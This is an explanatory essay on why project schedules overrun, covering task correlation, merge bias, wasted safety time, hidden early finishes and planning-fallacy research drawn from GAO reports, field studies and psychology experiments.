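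In practice, the ranges people give are often too symmetrical for the three-point formula to correct the total. Jørgensen compared five companies' three-point estimates for the same project. In the typical company, the minimum and maximum were 20 percent below and above the most likely value. With symmetrical figures like these, the formula returns the most likely value unchanged, so the planner still ends up adding most likely values.

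A planner can also add up estimates that mean different things. In the running example, four people gave 6, 8, 10 and 19 days for the same kind of task, so their estimates add up to a 43-day plan for four such tasks. That plan has a nearly even chance of being long enough, but only because the cautious estimate offsets the optimistic ones. If someone who says 6 days replaces the cautious person, the plan falls to 30 days and has about a 7 percent chance of being long enough.

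### Tasks that run late together

The figure of 138 days assumes that good and bad luck on different tasks cancel out. On real projects, the same cause often delays several tasks at once. In GAO's example, if a new technology is less mature than the planners assumed, design, fabrication and testing will probably all take longer. Similarly, if a contractor's staff work more slowly than expected, all their tasks take longer. Some work, such as project administration, also grows when other work does.

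Trietsch and Baker model each task's duration as $Y_j = B X_j$, where $X_j$ varies independently from task to task and $B$ is the same for the whole project. If $B$ is 1.3, every task takes 30 percent longer than it would if $B$ were 1. Over a long chain of tasks, the variation in $X_j$ averages out, but the effect of $B$ does not, because it is the same for every task.

The next table applies this to the ten-task chain. Each task keeps the same distribution, and only the correlation between tasks changes, from none to perfect. In the middle row, the shared factor accounts for a little over a third of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

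| Correlation between tasks | Median of chain | Mean of chain | P90 of chain | Chance of exceeding 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 113 | 138 | 75% |
| 0.33 | 107 | 113 | 163 | 59% |
| 1 | 100 | 113 | 190 | 50% |

The mean is 113 days in every row. With perfect correlation, the chain behaves like one task multiplied by ten, so adding the tasks' P90s gives the chain's P90, and adding their medians gives its median. With the moderate correlation in the middle row, a plan of 138 days has a 78 percent chance of being enough, compared with 90 percent if the tasks were independent. The difference grows with the number of tasks. For 100 tasks, the P90 is 7 percent above the mean if they are independent and 41 percent above it with the shared factor. Planners who assume independence can therefore conclude that a large project needs almost no contingency. GAO's *Correlation between Cost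 Elements* makes the same point about budgets, because ignoring correlation makes the estimated range of outcomes too narrow and creates false confidence.

Trietsch and Baker tested the independence assumption on the total activity time of real projects. For a family of five projects, they used the estimates to calculate the probability of a total no larger than the actual one. Two of the five probabilities were below 1 percent and one was above 99 percent. If the tasks had been independent and the estimates sound, three or more results that extreme would occur less than once in 10,000 such families. In another family of nine projects, eight would have missed supposedly 90 percent safe dates, mainly because the estimates were consistently optimistic and to a lesser extent because of the independence assumption. When Trietsch and Baker instead based each project's date on the other eight projects,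 eight of the nine would have met their 90 percent dates. Fourteen projects are a small sample, but they show that the independence assumption can be badly wrong.

### Where paths meet

Most projects also have tasks that run in parallel and then meet, such as several components that must all be ready before final testing can start. If four paths each have an 80 percent chance of being on time, and are independent, the chance that all four are on time is $0.8^4$, or 41 percent. Planners call this effect merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of an electrical test and a plumbing test, each 60 percent likely to finish on time. The chance that both do is 36 percent, and adding a third test with the same odds lowers it to 22 percent.

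Suppose four teams each do a copy of the 10-day task in parallel, and each promises its P80 of 15.2 days. For an 80 percent chance that all four finish on time, each team would need a 95 percent chance of finishing on time, which takes about 22 days. A 15.2-day plan is therefore a week short, even though every team estimated correctly and cautiously. If the teams gave their medians instead, the chance of all four finishing within 10 days would be only about 6 percent.

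Druker (2010) points out that parallel tasks usually leave the planned date with a low chance of success even if each task is as likely to be early as late, so lopsided distributions are not the cause. Druker adds that correlation affects a schedule's mean finish date as well as its spread. Correlation helps at a merge because paths that run late together delay the milestone only once. For the four teams, the latest finishes after about 18 days on average if they are independent and after 11.3 if they are perfectly correlated, and their chance of all meeting the P80 rises from 41 to 80 percent. Shared causes therefore make a long chain riskier but a merge safer, so a planner cannot allow for them with a single adjustment.

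GAO found a more extreme merge in the schedule for a US Coast Guard ship, the third National Security Cutter. In February 2011, the milestone that worried officials most, a preliminary delivery, was already five days behind and had 57 paths leading into it. Even if each path had independently had a 99 percent chance of being on time, the milestone would have had only a 56 percent chance. Nobody had simulated the schedule because the contract did not require it. A management review two months earlier had listed only one risk.

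A simulation accounts for chains, merges and correlation together by drawing a duration for every activity, working out the finish date, and repeating this thousands of times. The result is only as good as the distributions and risks that people supply. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a simulation of the construction of a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas, with 6,098 activities and 20 risks drawn largely from interviews with experts. GAO judged the deadline of 29 August 2011 very unlikely to be met. The simulation's P50 was 1 March 2012 and its P80 was 17 May. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted the building on 14 December 2011, after the deadline but earlier than at least 90 percent of the simulated finish dates. This single result does not prove that the simulation was too pessimistic, and GAO says that such forecasts assume managers do nothing more to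 reduce the risks. But it gives no reason to think the simulated dates were accurate either.

### The work between tasks

Adding up task estimates also leaves out any work that is not on the list. Planners forget some tasks, and they tend to underestimate the effort of coordinating people and fitting their work together. A team of $N$ people has $N(N-1)/2$ possible lines of communication, so a team of four has six and a team of 12 has 66.

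In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) tested whether people allow for this. They asked executive students, in 34 pairs and 33 teams of four, to build a human figure from 50 Lego pieces. Only one team member at a time could look at the model, and only before building began, so the teams had to share what they had seen. At another university, 178 students predicted how much labour the teams would need, with a small bonus for accuracy. They predicted 23 person-minutes (one person working for one minute) for pairs and 30 for teams of four, but pairs took 36 and teams of four took 53. The larger teams still finished sooner, in about 13 minutes against 18. Twenty teams had not finished when time ran out after 30 minutes, and the researchers counted them as taking 30, so the true averages were higher.

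The predictors had not built anything themselves, but a second experiment found the same pattern among people who did. Eighty students predicted the labour for a 188-piece set before learning whom they would work with or how large their team would be. They predicted 34 person-minutes for pairs and 43 for teams of four, but pairs took 72 and teams of four took 112. Another 197 students who only made predictions thought team size would make almost no difference. When asked for their reasoning, 54 percent mentioned the advantages of more people and 38 percent mentioned the disadvantages.

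Neither experiment asked anyone to add up a list of tasks, so they are direct evidence that people underestimate joint work but only indirect evidence that task lists omit it. Staats and colleagues suspect that lists make the problem worse, because breaking work into pieces draws attention to the pieces rather than to joining them.

They also examined 1,118 projects at a software company, where trained sales staff made the estimates. The typical project took slightly less effort than estimated, but larger teams tended to exceed their estimates by more. Having 18 more people on a team, about one standard deviation, was associated with 3.5 percentage points more overrun. Some of these teams may have been large because managers added people to late projects. The pattern remained when the researchers counted only people who had worked on a project by its midpoint, though this does not completely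 rule out that explanation. *Scaling Up, Splitting Apart* (Barboni, Bohsali and Giannone, 2026) reports an experiment in rural India that avoids the problem by randomly assigning 1,582 women to production teams of 5, 8 or 12. Output per person was lower in larger teams, but the researchers did not ask anyone to forecast it.

All the team-size forecasts concern labour, and Staats and colleagues left the study of missed deadlines to future research. A team can use more hours than planned and still deliver on time by working overtime. Staats and colleagues suggest that organisations measure how labour grows with team size on their own past projects and scale their estimates by that factor.

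## Why do padded projects still finish late?

Ten people who each give a P90, and who each start as soon as the person before them finishes, will almost certainly meet their 190-day plan. Real projects do far worse. Many project managers attribute this to people wasting the safety time in their estimates. Project records partly support this explanation, but it accounts better for projects that finish slightly late than for those that finish very late.

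### How late projects run

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares NASA and SpaceX missions. It includes schedule data for 137 missions.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 122 | 15 |
| Share that finished late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Mean overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Median overrun | 34.8% | 28.8% |

The comparison of NASA and SpaceX overruns measures NASA missions from the final investment decision and SpaceX missions from the signing of the contract, both until the first successful launch. Planners usually know more when they sign a contract than when they decide to invest, so the comparison probably favors SpaceX. The difference in overruns could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48), although with only 15 SpaceX missions the test could have missed a real difference.

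About nine in ten NASA missions finished late. If the promised dates had been P80s, only about two in ten would have. Comparing promised with actual durations can't show whether the dates contained little safety or the teams used it up. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think that SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, deliberately sets optimistic dates to motivate his staff and attract customers and investors. They base this on his record at several companies, not on SpaceX's internal estimates. If they are right, the SpaceX dates were closer to targets than to estimates, and its overruns are weak evidence about padding. A supplier can also miss every date and still keep close to its price. SpaceX's customers paid on average only 1.1 percent more than the contract price.

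### How safety time gets used up

Goldratt's followers describe several ways people waste safety time. One is student syndrome, named after students who win extra time for an assignment and still start it at the last moment. Project Smart's *Critical Chain Project Management Reduces Project Lead Time* attributes it to the belief that the due date is far off compared with the time the work needs. Someone with 19 days for the 10-day task has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time if they start at once, and a 50 percent chance if they wait nine days. The delay seems harmless because most problems with a task only come to light once work begins.

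Parkinson's law is the claim that work expands to fill the time allowed. Cyril Northcote Parkinson introduced it in a humorous 1955 essay in *The Economist* that drew on his years in the British civil service (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). In projects, people often fill the extra time with polishing. *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)*, an online guide to Goldratt's methods, describes people who finish the essential work early and spend the remaining days improving it, or who slow down.

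According to the guide, people hide early finishes to protect their safety time, which they have fought for in past negotiations and know from experience they often need. Someone who hands in a 19-day task on day 8 gives the manager grounds to allow only 8 days next time.

Even if people report finishing early, the person doing the next task may not be ready. That person planned to start on a certain date and is probably busy with other work, some of it already late. The project then loses the time saved, although nobody has been lazy or secretive.

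Switching between projects can also delay them. Suppose one person has a 10-day task on each of three projects. If she does them one after another, she finishes on days 10, 20 and 30. If she instead works five days on each in turn to keep all three managers happy, she finishes on days 20, 25 and 30. Two projects get their work later and none gets it sooner, even before counting the time she loses picking up each task again.

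### Why delays pass down a chain and gains do not

Suppose Ana has a 10-day task, and Ben needs her results to start his own task on day 10 as planned. If Ana takes 13 days, Ben starts on day 13. If she takes only 7, he still starts on day 10, either because she doesn't hand over her results early or because he is busy with other work. If the two outcomes are equally likely, Ana takes 10 days on average, but Ben starts a day and a half late on average.

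The effect of this on a whole project depends on what people do with the time. The next table shows three possibilities for the chain of ten 10-day tasks, each with a P90 estimate of 19 days.

| What happens after an early finish | Average finish | Chance of finishing by day 190 |
|---|---|---|
| The next task starts at once | Day 113 | 99.9% |
| The next task waits for its planned date | Day 183 | 86% |
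| Every task takes at least 19 days, whenever it starts | Day 195 | 35% |

In the middle row, the project wastes 70 days but usually still meets its date, because someone who receives work late has 19 days for a task that typically takes 10 and can often catch up. The last row shows the strictest form of Parkinson's law, in which people treat the estimate as an allowance of 19 days that starts when the work reaches them. The plan then holds only if none of the ten tasks overruns, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. Real teams probably fall somewhere between these two rows. Where parallel paths merge, one late path also cancels the time gained on all the others.

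Wasted safety can therefore make a heavily padded project late about two times in three, but the average finish in the last row is only 3 percent over the plan. Under the same strict rule, the overrun depends heavily on which figure people gave as their estimate.

| Figure planned for each task | Planned total | Average total if early finishes count | Average total if every task takes at least its planned time | Average overrun in that case |
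|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 78 | 113 | 119 | 53% |
| Median | 100 | 113 | 128 | 28% |
| P80 | 152 | 113 | 163 | 7% |
| P90 | 190 | 113 | 195 | 3% |

These averages hold even if the tasks tend to run late together, because means always add. Student syndrome makes the result worse, but not dramatically. If everyone with a P90 estimate also waits until only 10 of the 19 days are left, the chain takes 218 days on average, an overrun of 15 percent. Greater uncertainty does not change much either. In the field data that Trietsch and Baker reviewed, the standard deviation of activity times was typically about as large as the mean, compared with about half the mean for the 10-day task. With that much spread, the P90 plan overruns by 6 percent.

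An average overrun as large as NASA's 57 percent is therefore hard to explain by wasted safety alone. In this example, an overrun that large requires a plan built from figures close to the mode, which contain almost no safety to waste.

### Hidden earliness in project records

If people hide early finishes, records should show many tasks finishing exactly on time and few finishing early. Trietsch and colleagues modelled this with what they call the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core. In its simplest form,

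$$X = \max(q, Y)$$

where $Y$ is the time the task would really have taken, $q$ is its planned time and $X$ is the time on record. If $Y$ is longer than planned, the record shows the true figure, and if it is shorter, the record shows the plan. In a more general version, people hide only some of their early finishes, and that fraction is called the Parkinson propensity.

For the 10-day task with a plan of 10 days, half of all records would show exactly 10. The mean would rise from 11.3 days to 12.8, while the standard deviation would fall from 6.0 days to 4.9. Baker and Trietsch (2010) prove in *Research Notes for Appendix A* that hiding early finishes never shortens the average or increases the spread. Managers who judge by the records may therefore mistake slow teams for predictable ones.

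In this model nobody hides a late finish, so the late tasks still follow the right-hand side of the true distribution. A statistician can fit a lognormal curve to them and infer the missing left-hand side.

Colin and Vanhoucke (2015), in *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies*, tested the model on 51 real projects, most of them in construction. Their example is a commercial building project worth about €1.5 million, which was planned for 291 working days and took 360, an overrun of 24 percent. According to the records, 35 of its 71 activities finished exactly on time, 14 early and 22 late.

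Colin and Vanhoucke divided each activity's actual duration by its planned duration and tested whether the ratios followed a lognormal distribution. The ratios failed, mainly because so many were exactly 1, and removing the 35 on-time activities did not help. Colin and Vanhoucke then also removed half of the late activities, to restore the balance between early and late ones, but the rest still failed. The data passed only after they also corrected for rounding, since people had recorded durations in whole days. By then only 25 of the 71 activities were left, and a test on so few points will often miss a poor fit.

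Only 24 of the 51 projects had records complete enough to test, and the model fitted 13 of them. One fitted without any correction, ten after the researchers removed the on-time activities, and two only after every correction. The other 11 did not fit at any stage. The model therefore describes some projects well, but it does not hold for projects in general.

A follow-up from Ghent University, *A Statistical Method for Estimating Activity Uncertainty Parameters to Improve Project Forecasting* (2019), used a larger version of the database, with 125 projects. It had to leave out 14 because every activity in them had finished exactly on time. The final set of 83 projects had 5,068 activities. By sorting each project's activities into groups with similar behaviour, the researchers got up to 95 percent of the groups to fit. But they allowed groups as small as three activities, and they acknowledge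 that very small groups pass too easily. They also point out that some activities really do finish on time, so not every on-time record hides an early finish.

The habit of hiding early finishes varies between organisations and managers. In nine projects that Trietsch and Baker studied, all run by the same manager, not one activity was recorded as finishing early. In another set of records, covering six managers, one hid noticeably more early finishes than the others.

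### Did the work slow down, or only the reporting?

Suppose a task needed 7 days of work but was recorded as taking 10. The worker may have slowed down, started three days late, or finished on day 7 and not reported it until day 10. Or the next person may have started on day 7, and someone later copied the planned date into the column for actual dates. The project loses three days in the first three cases and none in the last. The 14 projects with perfect records may have been recorded carelessly, since it is hard to believe that every activity in a project would end on its planned day.

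Planned and actual durations cannot distinguish these cases, because all of them produce the same record. Hours booked, file histories or the next task's actual start date might, though hours booked would not show whether someone had worked slowly. Baker and Trietsch say that their data so far support hidden earliness, which they consider a simpler hypothesis than expanding work. But work that expands exactly to the deadline would produce the same cluster of on-time finishes. *Parkinson's law and its implications for project management*, by Gutierrez and Kouvelis, models expanding work mathematically, with workers responding to the time they have. If work expands only partway, so that a 7-day job takes 8 or 9 days when people have 10, records should show many slightly early finishes and no large cluster at exactly 10 days.

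Experiments can directly measure whether people work more slowly when given more time. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) asked 116 people to solve the same digital jigsaw puzzle with a 5-minute limit, a 15-minute limit or no limit. The groups averaged 2.24, 2.75 and 2.23 minutes, respectively. The 15-minute group took about a fifth longer than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant and was much smaller than it would have been if the work had expanded to fill the time.

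The researchers also asked other people to guess how long the workers had taken, with a bonus for accuracy. The average guess was 3.49 minutes for the 5-minute limit and 6.89 minutes for the 15-minute limit. These people expected the longer limit to slow workers far more than it did. Goswami and Urminsky think that people associate long deadlines with big jobs, so a long limit makes a task look larger. In a related experiment described in Chicago Booth Review, most people in the role of manager chose an expensive flat fee over paying by the minute when workers had a long time limit, because they expected the workers to use the time.

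Parkinson's law may still hold in offices despite this experiment. The workers earned a flat fee and could leave as soon as they finished, so they had good reason to be quick, whereas an employee who finishes early may get more work or a shorter estimate next time. The experiment also compared only generous limits, since even the 5-minute limit was more than twice what most people needed. Goswami and Urminsky cite older laboratory studies in which people took longer when they had more time, and they say that the conditions for this are not well understood. A workplace that praises people for hitting their dates resembles the experiment by Lorko and colleagues, in which people could benefit from giving a long estimate and waiting. In such a workplace, a long estimate can make the work take longer.

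### Other explanations for late projects

Projects may also be late because managers cut the padding out of the plan, because the estimates were never generous, because the scope grew, or because a few delays were too large for any normal margin to absorb. The records would look different under each explanation.

| Explanation | What task records should show | What project overruns should look like |
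|---|---|---|
| People wasted the safety | Many tasks exactly on time, few early | Frequent but small |
| Managers cut the padding | Tasks late against the plan but close to what staff first asked for | Largest where the cuts were largest |
| Estimates were never generous | The typical task takes longer than estimated | Common and sizeable, even without cuts |
| The scope grew | Original tasks near their estimates, plus tasks missing from the plan | In proportion to the added work |
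| A few delays were extreme | Most tasks near their estimates, a few many times over | Mean far above the median |

A moderate cut to a heavily padded plan causes only a small overrun. If a director takes 20 percent off the 190-day plan and every task still fills its reduced allowance, the chain overruns by 7 percent on average. A cut of half, to 95 days, produces an overrun of 33 percent. Managers may well make such cuts, but checking would require the estimates that staff gave before the cut. Colin and Vanhoucke's method uses only planned and actual durations, so it can't show whether anyone had reduced the plan.

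Some late projects may never have had padded estimates. Trietsch and Baker report that none of their field data sets had pessimistic estimates on average, which they say contradicts a crucial assumption of critical chain scheduling, Goldratt's method of removing the safety margin from task estimates. Even when estimates are optimistic, as in the nine-project family, some tasks take less time than estimated, so people can still hide early finishes.

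The results from Colin and Vanhoucke's 13 fitted projects are more mixed. In six, the typical activity took at least 22 percent longer than planned, and in one of these it took almost three times as long as planned. In four, it was within about 10 percent of the plan. In the other three, all office finishing works, it took between 41 and 73 percent of the planned time, so those estimates were generous. For most of the projects, these figures leave out activities recorded as finishing exactly on time. If those activities actually finished early, the true durations were even shorter.

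The share of tasks that finish late gives a rougher check on how cautious the estimates were, because hiding early finishes doesn't change it. In the €1.5 million building project, 49 of the 71 activities, or 69 percent, finished on time or early. If people only hid early finishes, the estimates were more cautious than a median, which would be met half the time, but less cautious than those in Goldratt's account, which would be met 80 or 90 percent of the time. Student syndrome would make some tasks late that could have been on time, so the estimates may have been more generous than this suggests.

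The estimates were also low enough for wasted early finishes to matter. A chain of tasks planned at the P69, with the spread that Colin and Vanhoucke fitted to this project, would overrun by about 19 percent if every early finish were wasted. That is most of the actual 24 percent overrun, but the comparison is rough because the project had parallel paths and recorded some early finishes. People's optimism about their own work, which the next section examines, could explain why estimates start low.

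**Growing scope.** If a client adds three tasks to the ten-task chain, the project will take about 30 percent longer even if every estimate was right. Whether this counts as an overrun depends on the baseline, because the client may have agreed to wait for the extra work. Records can settle the question if they include both the original and final lists of activities. Colin and Vanhoucke found activities that were missing from the original plan, such as work added when the scope changed and cleaning up at the end. They removed these activities because the ratio of actual to planned time made no sense for them, so their results leave out some of the delay that growing scope would cause. Polishing makes overruns even harder to distinguish from added scope, since a worker who spends spare days on improvements is also adding scope, although nobody asked for it.

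A normal margin may fail because the worst delays are much larger than planners imagine. The National Programme for IT, a plan to digitise the health service in England, started in 2002 with a budget of £2.3 billion. According to Ansar and Flyvbjerg, the figure had risen to £12.4 billion by 2011, when the government decided to dismantle the programme. This was a cost overrun rather than a delay, but no margin of the size discussed so far would have covered it.

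A margin gives less protection when the distribution of durations has a heavier tail. For the 10-day task, doubling the allowance from 20 to 40 days cuts the risk of an overrun about thirtyfold, from 8 percent to 0.3 percent. Under a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the chance of exceeding a duration $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, doubling the allowance cuts the risk only by a factor of 2.8, so an 8 percent risk at 20 days would become 3 percent at 40 days and 1 percent at 80. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or less, so is the mean. The average of past projects is then a poor guide, because the next extreme case can change it greatly.

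NASA's mean overrun is well above its median, as this explanation predicts, but these two figures do not require a power law. A lognormal distribution with a sigma of about 0.55, close to that of the 10-day task, would match both. However, it predicts that about three in ten missions would finish on time, and only one in ten of NASA's did. Teams that hide early finishes or use up the spare time could produce that difference.

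The clearest sign of extreme uncertainty in Colin and Vanhoucke's data is an organisational development project in the education sector. Its fitted sigma was 3.06, which would put the P90 of an activity at about 50 times its median, compared with about two to four times in their construction projects. *A Statistical Method for Estimating Activity Uncertainty Parameters to Improve Project Forecasting* later reported that this project contained clear outliers that the earlier study had missed, so a few odd records may have inflated the figure. Removing outliers is sensible if they are recording errors, but it also removes any genuine extreme delays, so the cleaned data can't show how common such delays are.

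## Are people's own predictions too optimistic?

Estimates that start out too low would explain large overruns better than wasted padding does. Psychologists have mostly tested whether estimates start low by asking people when they will finish something and then checking when they do. In these studies, people often underestimate how long their own work will take, sometimes badly. But the bias shrinks or reverses for short tasks, and for people who would suffer from being late.

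### What counts as the planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report they published as a journal article in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even when they have often missed their schedules before. Someone commits the planning fallacy when they predict that a task will go close to plan despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. Underestimating a kind of work they have never done before is a different mistake.

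Kahneman and Tversky blamed optimistic predictions on the inside view, which means estimating from the details of the project itself. A building finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong with the deliveries, the workforce or the weather. Each problem may be unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can dismiss every one. But if ten independent problems each have a 7 percent chance, at least one will happen about half the time. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people don't intuitively allow for this, and that they would make better estimates by asking how long similar projects usually take.

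*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a broader "planning fallacy writ large" that includes underestimates of cost, schedule and risk and overestimates of benefits. The Sydney Opera House is a standard example. In 1957 its planners expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. Promoters of a public building may give a low figure to win approval, though, so an overrun like this can't show what they believed. To learn that, researchers need to study people with less reason to mislead.

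### What students predicted and what happened

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies with university students. The first followed 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for their most accurate prediction of when they would submit it, then for the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

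| Prediction | Average days from the call | Students who finished within it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

The average thesis took 64 percent longer than its author's most accurate prediction. That average leaves out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later, so the true average was higher.

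The students' worst-case estimates suggest that they were too optimistic, though the ambiguity of the word "estimate" could explain part of this result. Someone who correctly states the most likely duration of the 10-day task will finish within it only 31 percent of the time, almost the same as the students' 30 percent, so the students might have been good forecasters who gave the mode. But if their average estimate of 33.9 days were the mode of a distribution shaped like that of the 10-day task, the P90 would be about 83 days, and their average worst case was only 48.6. Only half of them finished by their worst-case date, which was supposed to assume that everything had gone wrong.

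The other studies used shorter and more ordinary tasks.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished within the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School project for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal task for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

For the first two rows, the researchers asked 104 students to name a school project and a personal task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. Nearly all could name a school project, but only about three-quarters could name a personal task. The students reported their own finish dates, and the averages again leave out tasks still unfinished when the study ended. The students had said they were 74 percent sure of finishing the school project on time and 70 percent sure of the personal task, so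 they did not mean their predictions as hopes or best cases. To check whether students were giving early dates to make a good impression, Buehler and colleagues told some of them in advance that the study would compare predictions with results. These students were just as optimistic as the rest.

The predictions were still useful. Students who expected to take longer to finish their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. Their worst-case dates were less biased than their best guesses but missed by about as much on average, 23.2 days against 22.6, because the later dates made some predictions too long and left others too short. Adding the same margin to every project estimate should likewise reduce the average bias but leave individual estimates about as unreliable as before.

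### What people think about while predicting

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, 71 percent of the average student's thoughts were about how they would do the work. Only 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 7 percent were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well. Past problems made up 1 percent of thoughts.

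This fits the idea that people plan instead of looking back, but it does not prove that planning causes the bias. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past than the others, but so few mentioned it that the study could hardly have detected a difference. People may also leave out things that influence them, as the students rarely mentioned their deadlines even though their predicted dates followed them closely.

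People can remember past delays and still dismiss them. The same 78 students described a project of their own that had run later than they expected, and a similar case involving a friend. Independent raters judged the students' explanations for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to that one project than their explanations for their friends' delays. A student who blames a broken computer for last month's late essay has little reason to expect this month's to be late. However, the raters did not know whether the explanations were true, and the students chose which delays to describe, so they may have picked exceptional ones.

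A better test used the computer tutorial in the last row of the table. The tutorial took about an hour, students had a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when they finished. Before predicting, one group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, typically about a day before, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. They still predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. Another group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60 percent of them finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29 percent of students who had no prompting.

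Remembering the past had little effect on people's predictions until they connected it to the task at hand. But even when students were prompted to make that connection, their predictions were off by 1.9 days on average, no better than the 1.8 days for students who weren't prompted. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that writing any gloomy story might have worked as well, even without the memories. Predicting their usual finishing time would also have been inaccurate, because the students finished this assignment much earlier than they said they usually did.

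### Predicting for someone else

Buehler and colleagues then asked another 123 students to predict when students from the unprompted tutorial group would finish. Each observer saw one student's deadline and prediction. Some also saw the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, some saw the student's record of past assignments, and some saw both.

| | Predicted days | Average miss | Mentioned possible problems |
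|---|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | 5.5 | 1.8 days | 10% |
| Observers shown the students' thoughts | 8.0 | 2.8 days | 59% |
| Observers shown the past record | 8.8 | 2.7 days | 34% |
| Observers shown both | 8.7 | 2.6 days | 37% |

The students took 6.8 days, so the observers were too pessimistic by about as much as the students were too optimistic. The past record made only a small difference. Even observers who saw only the students' own plans predicted a later finish than the students did, and these observers were the most likely to mention possible problems. People judging someone else's plan seem to look for reasons to doubt it.

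A manager who adds time to a subordinate's estimate is in much the same position as these observers. In Goldratt's account, each level of management adds a margin to protect itself, but some managers may honestly believe that the work will take longer than their subordinate says. Judging by the observers' figures, a manager could be right to add something and still add too much. This won't hold in every case, because Buehler and colleagues expect observers to underestimate when someone does worse than their past record.

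### Biased memory, motivation and power

Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed a different explanation in 2005, arguing that people do consult their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, paying more attention to memory would not help much.

The two explanations predict different results for unfamiliar work. If people underestimate because they ignore their experience, the bias should be largest when they have none. If they underestimate because their memory is faulty, the bias should disappear when they have nothing to remember. In one experiment, 45 students folded three origami rabbits. Those who predicted the time beforehand gave a median of 20 minutes and took 11. Those who estimated it afterwards gave 10 minutes and had taken 13.5. In a larger experiment with 544 students, people who had folded three rabbits slightly underestimated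 both how long they had taken and how long three more would take. These results favor the memory explanation, at least for short laboratory tasks.

Correcting people's memories should then improve their predictions. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had previously taken to count paper or write an essay, and told people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades how long others took to do a task. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments, whereas prompting in the tutorial study removed the bias but left the typical error as large as before.

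A later set of experiments did not find the same benefit. In *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (Thomas and König, 2018), students formatted an essay a week after either formatting the same essay or building a 68-piece toy castle. Students who had formatted the essay before made less biased predictions the second time. Telling students exactly how long the first task had taken made no difference, even in an experiment that prompted some of them to recall the figure. Only the last of the three experiments withheld the figure from some students, so this is weak evidence that feedback doesn't help.

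Biased memory is a poor explanation for the tutorial study. The students remembered finishing their assignments about a day before the deadline, which should have made them predict late dates, but they predicted early ones. The tutorial took an hour and they had several days to do it, so misjudging its length could not explain a delay of more than a day. Their mistake was about when they would get round to it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, a review of research on time predictions, point out that many studies fail to separate the hours that work takes from the date it is finished. Memory bias may distort estimates of the hours while the inside view distorts predictions of the date, because a plan for one task leaves out everything else that will take up time that week. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie themselves wrote, in a reply to critics, of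 memory bias coexisting with the planning fallacy.

People may also predict an early finish because they want one. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking is sometimes responsible but said the fallacy often occurs even when people are penalised for underestimating. Buehler and colleagues note that a missed prediction hardly mattered to the students with the computer tutorial if they met the deadline, and that an optimistic one may have encouraged them to start. Some optimism would then be harmless or even useful to the person predicting, though not to a colleague waiting for the result. At the time, Buehler and colleagues were still running experiments on the effect of motivation.

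Power over others seems to make the bias worse. *How long will it take?* (Weick and Guinote, 2010) reports four studies in which people with more power made more optimistic and less accurate time predictions. Some participants had real control over outcomes, others were prompted to think about power, and the last study compared people who differed in how powerful they were. Powerful people appeared to focus more narrowly on the goal and ignore other information. Differences in mood, general optimism or confidence in one's own abilities did not explain the result.

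This offers a second reason why senior managers might cut estimates. In Goldratt's account, they cut because they know that staff have padded, but a director may also sincerely think the estimate is too long. Observing other people's work should make her more pessimistic, but having power should make her more optimistic. Neither set of experiments shows which influence would be stronger.

### How general the bias is

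In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Roger Buehler calls the planning fallacy remarkably robust. He says it affects household chores and subway construction, groups and individuals, and conscientious people as well as procrastinators. In the 2012 review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, engineering and management studies reported underestimation more often than overestimation, but psychology studies did not. Their later book, *Time Predictions*, reports no general tendency in either direction across all tasks and projects. The typical prediction was off by 20 to 30 percent.

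Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks studied. Laboratory tasks are short and leave little room for surprises, so people have fewer chances to be too optimistic. Software development is notorious for overruns, but most of the recorded tasks were small, and estimates for these were unbiased or too long. Among projects of at least 100 work hours, the median overrun was about 20 percent. People also overestimate how long a task will take when lateness has unpleasant consequences, such as when customers are waiting for food.

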